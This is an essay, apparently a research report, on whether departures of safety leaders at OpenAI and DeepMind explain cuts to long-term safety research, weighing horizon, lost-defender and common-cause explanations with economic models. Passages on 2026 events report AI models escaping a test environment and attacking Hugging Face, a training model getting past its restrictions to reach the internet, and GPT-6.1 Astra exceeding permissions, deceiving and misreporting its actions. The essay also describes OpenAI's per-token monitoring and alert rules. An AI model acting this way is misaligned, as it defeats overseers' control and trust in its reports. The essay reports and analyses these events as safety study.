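Founding a company takes longer, because a founder has to talk to investors and colleagues before raising large sums. Some of those conversations may well take place while the founder is still employed elsewhere. Investors have put huge sums into start-ups run by well-known AI researchers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after almost 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

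Future founders are therefore more likely than people who join a rival to expect their exit months in advance. They also have reason to care about their reputations among colleagues they may want to hire. Murati, for example, hired Weng and Zoph from OpenAI. A leader who hopes to do the same would be unwise to treat her colleagues' research badly before she leaves, and she might even protect it in the hope of continuing it at her own company.

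Publicly criticising an employer may improve a safety researcher's job prospects. Leike criticised OpenAI and moved to a rival that presents itself as more careful. That doesn't mean his criticism was insincere, and speaking out also risks putting off other employers.

### Did anyone plan to leave while still deciding on resources?

Hassabis comes closest, because he probably knew for some time, while still DeepMind's chief executive, that he might hand it over. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told staff that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" a new role for Hassabis, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*.

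Hassabis's authority may already have been shrinking. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him, and others described him as absent from work on Gemini. Google said he was present and worked across both its London and California time zones. In the memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of time "engaging externally".

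DeepMind turned towards quicker results before the handover. It organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and over the year to July 2026 it reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors, some of them to Gemini projects. A horizon problem would lead to something like this. But Google was also losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would push any chief executive towards products. And some of the reassigned authors moved to genomics and nuclear fusion, where results can take just as long.

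Hassabis also seems an unlikely person to sacrifice long-term research. Some people who had worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, although his allies denied that he neglected the business. Google's cloud executives reportedly welcomed his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, because they expected him to focus more on products. Hassabis is staying at Alphabet to work on long-term strategy and the effects of AGI on society, with few people reporting to him, so he will probably still be there when many of his earlier decisions succeed or fail.

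None of these changes specifically concerns safety budgets. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a move of about 90 AI responsibility staff, but the article appeared three weeks after the handover and doesn't show that Hassabis made the decision.

Dean must also have planned his exit. By the time he announced he was leaving, Google had agreed to be a founding investor in his start-up and to supply it with computing, and companies rarely settle such terms quickly. But there is no public evidence of when the talks began, or that Dean set safety budgets. If he was already planning to leave when Turner asked for his help over the Pentagon deal, he might have been less inclined to confront Google's management. That is speculation, and he may simply have disagreed with Turner.

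Sutskever may have expected for months that he would leave OpenAI. He was a central figure in the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), and he left the following May. His relationship with Altman can't have been easy in between. But someone who has just lost a struggle for control of a company probably has less say over its budget, and Sutskever had good reason to protect a safety team he had helped create.

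Murati's exit surprised outsiders, and it is unclear how long she had been considering it. About a month before he resigned, Robinson wrote publicly that he did not know whether OpenAI was changing fast enough. Turner had probably also thought about resigning during his months of campaigning. Both men were arguing for more caution at the time.

When Achiam announced his departure in July 2026, he said he had been considering it for a while. If he was already considering it in 2025, he to some extent foresaw his departure while still running Mission Alignment. However, OpenAI broke up his team months before he left, calling this a routine reorganisation, so he had little left to cut by the time he announced his departure. OpenAI's head of data centres, who left around the start of September 2026, also had little left to cut when he announced his. The company had already divided most of his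 job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

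## What happened to safety work before and after the departures?

Since 2024 OpenAI has broken up or reorganised five parts of its safety organisation. None of these cases has dates that clearly suggest a leader cut long-term work because she was about to leave. In the best-documented case, the team was short of computing power months before its leaders resigned, and other executives had turned down its requests. After most of the departures, OpenAI twice paused training and withheld a new model that had failed its safety tests.

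The table gives the five episodes in order. Dashes mark details that are not publicly clear.

| Team | Promised or in place | What changed | When its leader left | Who made the change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | About 25 people; 20% of computing power, promised in July 2023 | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | The same week | OpenAI's leadership | Staff moved to other teams, and several left |
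| AGI Readiness | – | It closed in October 2024 | The same month | – | Its economic research went to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | 7 people | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | July 2026 | OpenAI's leadership | Staff moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Several teams | They began reporting to a research executive in July 2026 | The same month | Mark Chen, chief research officer, announced it | Saachi Jain took over |
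| Preparedness | – | Its work went to several other teams at the end of July 2026, though OpenAI denies disbanding it | He took another job at OpenAI | – | Jain oversees the work |

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over those four years.

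The pledge was less generous than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, for example, that was 100,000 chips and the company then doubled its stock every year, the promised 20,000 chips would have fallen from a fifth of the total to 2.5% by July 2026. OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem rather than to the team itself, and expected many other teams to contribute.

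The team never received anything close to 20%, according to the half-dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). One of them said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still claimed to be keeping its word.

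The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That matches the slow start in the last reading, although it is unclear what the figure is a percentage of. But the people who spoke to Kahn clearly thought OpenAI had fallen short, and the company dissolved the team long before its fourth year.

OpenAI reassessed the team's computing allocation every quarter instead of giving it a fixed share. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing power between reviews, but Kahn's sources said senior executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

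Quarterly budgets give a departing leader more chances to cut slow research than annual ones. An executive who expected to leave in six months might take part in two of a four-year project's 16 or so quarterly reviews. She could also turn down requests for extra computing power at any time.

Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team that its requests for resources had been refused, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. On 25 September 2024, four months after the team closed, both announced that they were leaving. This episode comes closest of any at OpenAI to fitting the horizon argument, because executives with power over resources refused them to slow-paying safety work and then left.

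But there is no public evidence that either of them expected to leave when they refused the requests, some of which may date from 2023. They also shared the decisions with others, and the preference for quicker work did not depend on them. When Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who both still run OpenAI, replied with a plan that gave much more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on making future ones safe.

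At Eli Lilly, research spending recovered as soon as a new chief executive took over, which is consistent with a horizon problem. We can't run the same test on OpenAI because its Superalignment team no longer existed when Murati and McGrew left, so their successors had no allocation to restore.

Five of the people who spoke to Kahn said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of it from the start, and both accounts could be true.

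Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return and had no part in directing the team from then on, though he did not resign until May 2024. He therefore worked as co-head for closer to four months than ten. The sources also described him as the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Comparing the team's resources before and after May 2024 would therefore miss the earlier loss of his influence, which was probably the change that mattered most.

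OpenAI merged the team's work into its wider research, Goldman (2024) reported on the day Leike explained his resignation. The company told the remaining staff they would move to other jobs there.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that some of the researchers continued similar projects in their new teams. But he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder and alignment lead, who moved to Anthropic that month, according to Obsolete, an AI newsletter.

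Kokotajlo was not a neutral observer, since he had resigned in April after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, but his estimate is still useful because he knew many of the people involved. He described the exits as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. If he is right, much of the loss came from researchers who chose to leave and whom OpenAI did not replace, not from a departing leader cutting their jobs.

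### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team closed when he resigned in October 2024. Brundage said that Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, would take over the team's economic research, but he did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

The team's closure and Brundage's exit came at the same time, so the dates alone can't show which led to the other. The company may have closed the team because he was leaving, or he may have resigned because he saw that the company no longer wanted the team. Neither would be a horizon problem, because that would require Brundage to have neglected the team's long-term work while he was still running it, and nothing suggests that he did.

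OpenAI had announced its Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on the same day that Murati and McGrew said they were leaving. Platformer reports that the team promoted the company's mission, which may mean it mostly talked to staff and the public. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds much more like safety research.

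Disbanding the team in early 2026 may have cut safety work that is slow to produce results if the second account is right, but it may have affected little research if the first is right.

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* treats Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment. If that is right, OpenAI's dedicated long-term safety team shrank from about 25 people to seven and then disappeared. But some Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they did similar work, so comparing the two headcounts probably overstates the loss.

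Joshua Achiam resigned months after the team closed, so his resignation can't have caused the closure, although losing the team may have made him more willing to leave.

### Safety moves under research

Mia Glaese took charge of OpenAI's safety teams in the reorganisation that Mark Chen announced in July 2026. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, replaced Johannes Heidecke as interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

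Heidecke left after the reorganisation, according to WIRED, so his departure probably didn't cause it, unless he had already told Chen that he planned to go.

Chen's memo gave a different reason. OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on its safety staff. He wanted safety to influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. A team involved from the start can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, and may avoid having to choose just before release between approving a model and causing an expensive delay.

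Critics replied that safety staff who report to a research executive are less independent and have less power to block a launch, The Next Web notes. The executive may want the launch herself. But Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment, so the company put its safety teams under someone who already had responsibility for safety.

The reorganisation could have helped or hurt long-term work. Researchers who work alongside the people building models may find it easier to get computing power, but they may also spend more of their time on the next model release.

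A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the statement to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company gave ETV Bharat the same reply. OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.

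The Financial Times report and the denial both said that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for each risk. They differed on whether that arrangement still amounted to a Preparedness team. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have lost a job.

Brockman argued that the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The case for the change, according to The Next Web, is that colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, and many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for that reason.

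The drawback is that specialists who each assess one ability might miss the danger of a model that combines several. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at deceiving people could still be very dangerous if it used both abilities together. Whether Jain's oversight solves this problem depends on how much time and authority she has.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February 2026, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is at least as long-term a subject as his old one. The team had also survived a change of leader in 2025. So the departure of its leader doesn't explain what happened to the team, although Heidecke's exit from the job above Scandinaro's may have made a reorganisation easier.

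Most of the executives who reshaped OpenAI that summer were staying at the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and that Brockman was building a leadership team he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's next steps suggest that the turnover had not made it careless about safety in general. In July, some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out its response.

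OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) covered the announcement, and *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

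OpenAI had to move much of its research to more secure systems before the work could resume, and it said it was moving safety and alignment work first. This is a notable change in priorities, because two years earlier its executives had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra computing power. However, this is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how much computing power the safety researchers received after the move.

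OpenAI expanded its monitoring as well. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the model has done. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The system had an early test on 20 September, when a model in training got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the run continued for roughly two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed.

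OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and most other uses of them that involved tools. It said it would resume training only after improving its safeguards, including live monitoring and test systems secure enough to contain its models, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the incident. The company had planned to release it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

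Jain, by then head of safety systems, explained that the problem involved a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up on a hard task or take a shortcut. But a more persistent model may also be more likely to ignore limits that stand in its way.

The decision is good evidence against the idea that safety staff lost all their power when they began reporting to a research executive. Within three months of that change, their tests had stopped a major launch just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The decision also counts against the simple theory that executives who are about to leave favor quick results, because such an executive would have had good reason to push for the October release.

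But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Mother Jones reports that the company had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites and was investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. A company in that position might hold back a deceptive model whoever was in charge of safety. It is also unclear whether Jain made the decision or only recommended it.

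In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a dangerous product reaches the public. If a company makes that decision alone, new leaders can change it.

The greater caution seems to have lasted into the winter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from training to use by staff, and another before public release. The company also now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

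Nearly all of this work produces results too soon for a departing leader to have much reason to cut it, so the pauses don't show what happened to research that might produce results in 2030. OpenAI said in its August post that it is continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no figure.

Anthropic moved resources in the same direction without a change in leadership. In August 2026 it reassigned about 150 product engineers, six times the size of the Superalignment team, to security, reliability and privacy. However, reliability and privacy are only partly safety work and, again, most of the benefits should come quickly. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

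A company can shift heavily towards safety work that brings benefits quickly even when its chief executive isn't leaving, which makes it harder to attribute similar shifts at OpenAI to the turnover there.

### How much can outsiders measure?

No frontier AI company publishes audited figures for its safety spending, so anyone who wants to know whether safety work rose or fell around a departure has to rely on rougher measures. By contrast, Cazier could follow R&D spending under the same chief executive from year to year because American companies have to report it.

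| Measure | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff working on the safety of AGI | About 30, falling to about 16 (2024) | One former employee's estimate |
| Superalignment's share of computing power | About 1% to 2%, against the 20% pledged (2023–24) | Unclear what it is a share of |
| Computing power for monitoring at OpenAI | About 20% of the inference it monitors (August 2026) | Covers only quick-paying work |
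| Engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy at Anthropic | About 150 (August 2026) | Only partly safety work |
| Pause in reinforcement learning at OpenAI | 2 weeks (August 2026) | Measures delay rather than effort |
| Delay to early training at Anthropic | 6 weeks (2026) | Not a response to a safety incident, according to Anthropic |

The two 20% figures in the table measure different things. The 2023 pledge was for a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The 2026 figure is a share of inference, the computing a model uses to produce its output, and covers only the activities that OpenAI monitors. If those activities used 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring them would use another 6%. OpenAI says the computing power needed for monitoring varies a lot between kinds of training and evaluation.

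Even so, 6% would probably be several times what the Superalignment team received. OpenAI may well be devoting a larger share of its computing power to safety than it did in 2024, but a smaller share to long-term research. The published figures are not enough to confirm this, because OpenAI has not released a current one for alignment research.

A drop in safety staff is a larger relative cut when the rest of the company is growing. If OpenAI's research staff grew by half while the number of people working on the safety of AGI fell from 30 to 16, their share of the research staff fell by almost two-thirds. But these counts leave out people who worked on the safety of current models, whose numbers may have risen.

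Altman's comments suggest that the definition of safety work may also have changed. Tech Brew reported that he told The New Yorker his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company could truthfully report more safety spending if it counted more kinds of work as safety.

Testing time is harder to measure. Chen said in July that release cycles had become much shorter, which would leave less time to test each model unless testing started earlier. By November, OpenAI said that its new requirements slowed releases. Both statements could be true, since the pauses came between them. But a longer gap between releases doesn't necessarily mean more testing, because a company might spend the extra weeks repairing its security.

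Counting publications doesn't help much either. The latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page in mid-November 2026 included a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity product and new protections for teenagers. A tally would count each of these the same as a paper on controlling systems smarter than people, even though that paper might take three years to write. It would also miss work that OpenAI kept secret. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that researchers inside the company who wanted to publish on the dangers of AGI already felt a "chilling effect".

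Outside tests of the models are more independent. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. OpenAI may have neglected safety research, but the result could also have got worse even if the company had doubled its safety budget, because a more capable model can complete attacks that an older one would have failed at.

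The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November have access to some internal material, including training data and monitoring systems. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, according to thezvi, so they are unlikely to show how much the company spends.

Whether a company has disbanded a team can be a poor guide to how much of the team's work has stopped. If a company disbands a team of 25 and 20 of them continue the same research elsewhere in the company, it has lost about a fifth of the work. If it keeps the team but moves 20 people to fixing this year's product, it has lost about four-fifths. News reports will tend to cover the disbanding and miss the reassignments, which outsiders may never learn about.

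Cuts to research that is slow to produce results may also take years to have visible effects. If OpenAI dropped a five-year project in May 2024, nobody would miss its results until 2029. That makes it rash to blame the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 on the end of Superalignment. Crediting the July reorganisation with catching GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in September would also be rash, because people who had already left may have designed some of the tests that the model failed. Heidecke may have been one of them, since his work as head of safety systems had included evaluating models for dangerous capabilities.

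## Is the cause the leaver's horizon, the loss of a defender, or something else?

The departing leader's short time horizon is the weakest of the main explanations for what happened to OpenAI's safety teams. Superalignment looks more like a team that lost an argument with the executives above it, after which the one person who might have changed the outcome left. The changes of summer 2026 look more like part of a wider reorganization before a share listing. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the horizon argument at AI companies, and there have probably been too few departures for a test to be conclusive yet.

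### Five explanations

Suppose a company's long-term safety research shrinks in the year its safety lead resigns. The table lists five explanations and what we should see if each is right. A defender is someone who protects a piece of work by arguing for it, whether or not she controls its budget.

| Explanation | When the work falls | Who decides | Which work suffers | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
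| The leaver's short horizon | Before an exit she foresees | The leaver | Slow-paying work in her own budget | A successor who expects to stay |
| Loss of a defender | After she leaves or loses influence | Leaders who stay | Whatever she used to defend | An equally influential replacement |
| Disagreement | Before the exit, which it helps to cause | Leaders who stay | Work they value less than she does | A change of mind at the top |
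| A common cause, such as competition or a share listing | Around the time of the exit, including in teams that lost nobody | Top leadership | Anything that doesn't serve the new priority | An end to the pressure |
| Reorganisation with no fall in effort | It doesn't fall | Top leadership | None, although people and titles move | Nothing needs restoring |

Cuts would come before the exit in both a horizon problem and a disagreement, so we can't tell them apart by dates alone. We also need to know who made the cuts. It is a horizon problem if a safety lead shrinks her own five-year project because she will be gone before it produces anything, and a disagreement if her boss shrinks it over her objections and she resigns.

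Looking at teams whose leaders stayed can help detect a common cause. A company that wants to impress investors might cut long-range work in both robotics and safety, even if only the safety lead left. In that case, the safety lead's exit explains little of the cut to safety work.

Several explanations can be true at once. Competition might push a chief executive towards products, and the safety lead might quarrel with the chief executive and resign, which would make the next cut easier. If safety research falls from 100 units to 60 before she leaves and from 60 to 50 afterwards, her absence can explain at most 10 of the 50 lost units, though some of the earlier cuts could be due to her losing influence before she left.

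### Which explanations fit OpenAI?

Disagreement fits the Superalignment case well as an explanation. Jan Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a breaking point, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Other people had refused the team computing power before he resigned.

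The loss of a defender could also explain the shortage, if we count from November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever stopped working with the team, rather than from his resignation six months later. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that November. But at that time, according to Goldman, the company's board also lost three members who focused on AGI safety (Sutskever was probably one of them). Because the team lost support in the company and on the board at almost the same time, comparing the months before and after can't show which loss mattered more.

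Records of the team's requests for extra computing power would help distinguish disagreement from the loss of a defender as the cause. If OpenAI refused 80% of requests before November 2023 and 85% afterwards, Sutskever's influence would have made little difference. A rise from 30% to 85% would suggest that he, or his allies on the board, had been preventing the cuts. OpenAI has not published these records.

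OpenAI's leadership disbanded the Mission Alignment team while Joshua Achiam was still at the company, so the case fits neither the horizon explanation nor the lost-defender explanation.

A common cause is more plausible for the events of summer 2026, because the upheaval reached far beyond safety. Mint names 11 senior people who left OpenAI that year. Only four worked on safety or ethics, and the others included the heads of sales, marketing and robotics. The company was also under outside pressure. The Next Web reports that 42 state attorneys general who were investigating OpenAI served it with a subpoena shortly after it filed for a stock market listing. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI described the changes to its Preparedness team as streamlining before the listing, although the company later denied disbanding the team.

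The company may also have reorganised the work without reducing the effort put into it, since the same people still seem to be doing most of it. Dividing the work among several teams could still make it worse.

OpenAI also reorganises its safety teams often. According to The Next Web, in July 2026 the company put them under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. The site describes Mia Glaese's title, vice-president of research and safety, as new, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists it among the titles Lilian Weng held before she left in 2024.

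Frequent reorganisations will often coincide with exits by chance. If a company reorganises its safety teams every eight months, half of all exits will fall within two months of a reorganisation even if the two are unrelated.

### How juniors can restrain a leader who is about to go

Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2009) show in *The Internal Governance of Firms* that even a selfish chief executive about to retire may invest for the future, because she can't ignore everyone below her. The horizon argument leaves out this constraint on the departing leader.

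Their simplest model has two people. An old chief executive cares only about the money he can take out of the firm this year. A younger manager works under him and will take over when he retires. Events happen in this order:

1. He decides how much money to set aside for the firm's future, and uses audits and accounting controls to make the decision binding.
2. She sees the amount and decides how hard to work at learning the business, which costs her effort.
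3. The firm earns its cash for the year. It earns more if she has worked hard.
4. He takes everything he didn't set aside, and retires.
5. She inherits what is left.

If the departing leader invests k and his successor puts effort s into learning the business, he takes home C(s) − k, where C is the year's cash. Ignoring interest, she chooses s to maximize V(k, s) − s, where V is the value to her of running the firm next year. He gains nothing directly from the investment, so he will invest only if a larger k makes her work harder. That happens when a larger investment makes learning the business more valuable to her.

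Suppose the firm earns $10 million this year if the leader's successor works hard and $6 million if she coasts. Working hard costs her the equivalent of $1 million. The firm has $5 million of good projects it could fund. Once she is in charge, each dollar spent on them will bring her $1.50 if she has learned the business and $1 if she hasn't, so learning earns her an extra 50 cents for every dollar the current leader sets aside for them.

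| He sets aside | Her gain from learning | Does she work hard? | He takes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | No | $6m |
| $1m | $0.5m | No | $5m |
| $2m | $1m | Yes, just | $8m |
| $5m | $2.5m | Yes | $5m |

The departing leader sets aside $2 million, although he will never see any return on it. Taking all the cash would leave him $2 million worse off, because his subordinate would have nothing to work for. But he won't set aside more, whereas a leader who was staying would fund all $5 million of projects. His need to keep her working therefore preserves only two-fifths of the investment that would otherwise be lost to his short horizon.

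The mechanism works only if both the chief executive's and the manager's work matters. If he did nearly everything that mattered, he would have no reason to motivate her. For example, if her hard work raised this year's cash by only $1 million, he would not set aside $2 million to get it. If her job mattered far more than his, learning to do his job would do little for her. If that learning were worth only 10 cents to her on each dollar he set aside, he would have to set aside $10 million to get her to work hard.

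She doesn't need to complain, organise her colleagues or appeal to the board, because he knows she will work less. Acharya and colleagues call this "an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike."

Executives at large American companies match the roles in the model reasonably well. Those just below the chief executive are about four years younger than the chief executive on average, and nearly 80% of new chief executives were among the four highest-ranking executives below the chief executive a year earlier.

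Frontier AI companies fit it less well. Most of their chief executives are founders who have stayed, and Acharya and colleagues say that internal governance is unnecessary when a founder cares about the firm's long-term future. A safety lead also can't usually expect to become chief executive. The hope of inheriting a well-funded research programme could motivate her in the same way, but only if she believes the funding will last. OpenAI's vague promise of 20% of its computing power was far from the binding commitment in step 1.

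### Do companies with younger executives invest more?

In *Subordinate Executives Horizon and Firm Policies*, Mekhaimer and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2019, excluding finance and utilities. They measured subordinates' horizons as 65 minus the average age of the senior executives below the chief executive. The average horizon was 12.6 years.

Companies whose subordinates had longer horizons increased their long-term investment faster. When subordinates were about five and a half years younger than average (one standard deviation), the yearly increase in capital spending was 14% larger than average. The difference is small in dollars. A company with $1 billion of assets would typically raise its capital spending by $6 million a year, compared with about $6.8 million with the younger team. These companies also got slightly more revenue from each increase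 in R&D, and paid out about 10% less of their profits as dividends.

Companies that plan to expand may hire younger executives, which could explain the link between executives' age and investment. Mekhaimer and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time. Whether or not R&D was included, the link held for capital spending but not for net investment in property and equipment. Even this comparison would show a link if a company changed its strategy and then hired younger executives to carry it out.

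They also used consumer prices in the executives' birth years to predict their horizons. Like the oil industry study, this method can't separate the effect of expecting to stay from the effect of being young.

There is less evidence on research than on buildings and machines. The investment tests examine R&D only in combination with other spending. When the study looked only at the highest-paid subordinate, the results that included R&D were no longer statistically significant. The finance chief's horizon mostly made no difference, perhaps because finance chiefs seldom become chief executives.

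Companies with younger subordinates also took more risk, with share prices about 2% more volatile for the same difference in age. Someone who hopes to take over a firm wants it to be valuable, and may push for faster growth as well as more patient research. A deputy who expects to run an AI company in ten years might support a risky bet on a more capable model. A long horizon favors work that eventually makes the company money, but it doesn't give anyone a financial reason to protect the public.

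The link with risk was weaker at companies where the chief executive was older or received a larger share of top executives' pay, which Mekhaimer and colleagues use as a sign of power. If the same is true of investment, subordinates may find it hard to influence the founders who run most frontier AI companies.

### Losing the person or losing her incentives

Both papers suggest that it matters who works under the chief executive and how long they expect to stay. If so, losing a long-serving safety lead may do more damage than anything she does because she expects to leave soon.

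Suppose a safety lead persuades her bosses to give long-term research $10 million of computing time each quarter, when it would otherwise get $4 million. In her last two quarters she pushes less hard and the research gets $8 million each time, a total loss of $4 million. Her successor has less influence, and the research gets an average of $7 million a quarter for the next two years. It loses another $24 million over that period, six times the loss from her last two quarters.

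These figures are invented, and the result depends on the successor. If an equally persuasive person took over at once, the only loss would be the $4 million. But influence probably takes time to build, and OpenAI's safety leads have lasted a median of 13 months. A team that gets a new lead every year may never have one who can win an argument about computing power, even if no lead eases off before leaving.

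The best evidence from an AI company that safety work is cut because it loses a defender is anonymous sources' account of Superalignment after it lost Sutskever. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after Johannes Heidecke left is some evidence against this explanation, although testing before a launch may need a defender less than slow research does.

The fear of losing people can also make a company fund safety work. In the example of the old chief executive, Acharya and colleagues assume the manager's other options are worth nothing, but a rival might offer her a job. If he sets aside $2 million, she gets $3 million next year for effort she values at $1 million, so staying is worth $2 million to her. An offer worth $1.5 million would not change what he invests. If the offer is worth $3.5 million, she will stay only if he raises the investment by half, to $3 million. He will agree if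 her leaving at once would cut this year's cash to $3 million, because he takes home $7 million if she stays. If the offer is worth more than $6.5 million, she will leave, because even funding every good project would not match it.

An offer she can take up after he retires has the opposite effect. What she learns will then be useful at another firm, so she may work hard whatever he leaves behind, which gives him no reason to leave anything. This may be why Acharya and colleagues think internal governance fails when employees are interchangeable across firms. A safety researcher's outside offers restrain her company only if it would suffer from losing her now.

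Safety researchers have somewhere else to go. Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group that included OpenAI's vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, and its vice-president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* describes a pattern since then of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers, including Leike, moving there. That makes a threat to leave believable. Anthropic also gains some of what OpenAI loses, so the total amount of safety research may not fall.

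There is little evidence that such threats have raised safety spending at OpenAI. Its staff showed their power in November 2023, when they rebelled against the board, but they used it to get Sam Altman rehired as chief executive. Staff pressure pushes a company towards whatever most of its valuable employees want, which may not be more safety research.

A threat to leave also stops working once someone carries it out. If the people who care most about safety leave first, those who remain may be less willing to make any threat.

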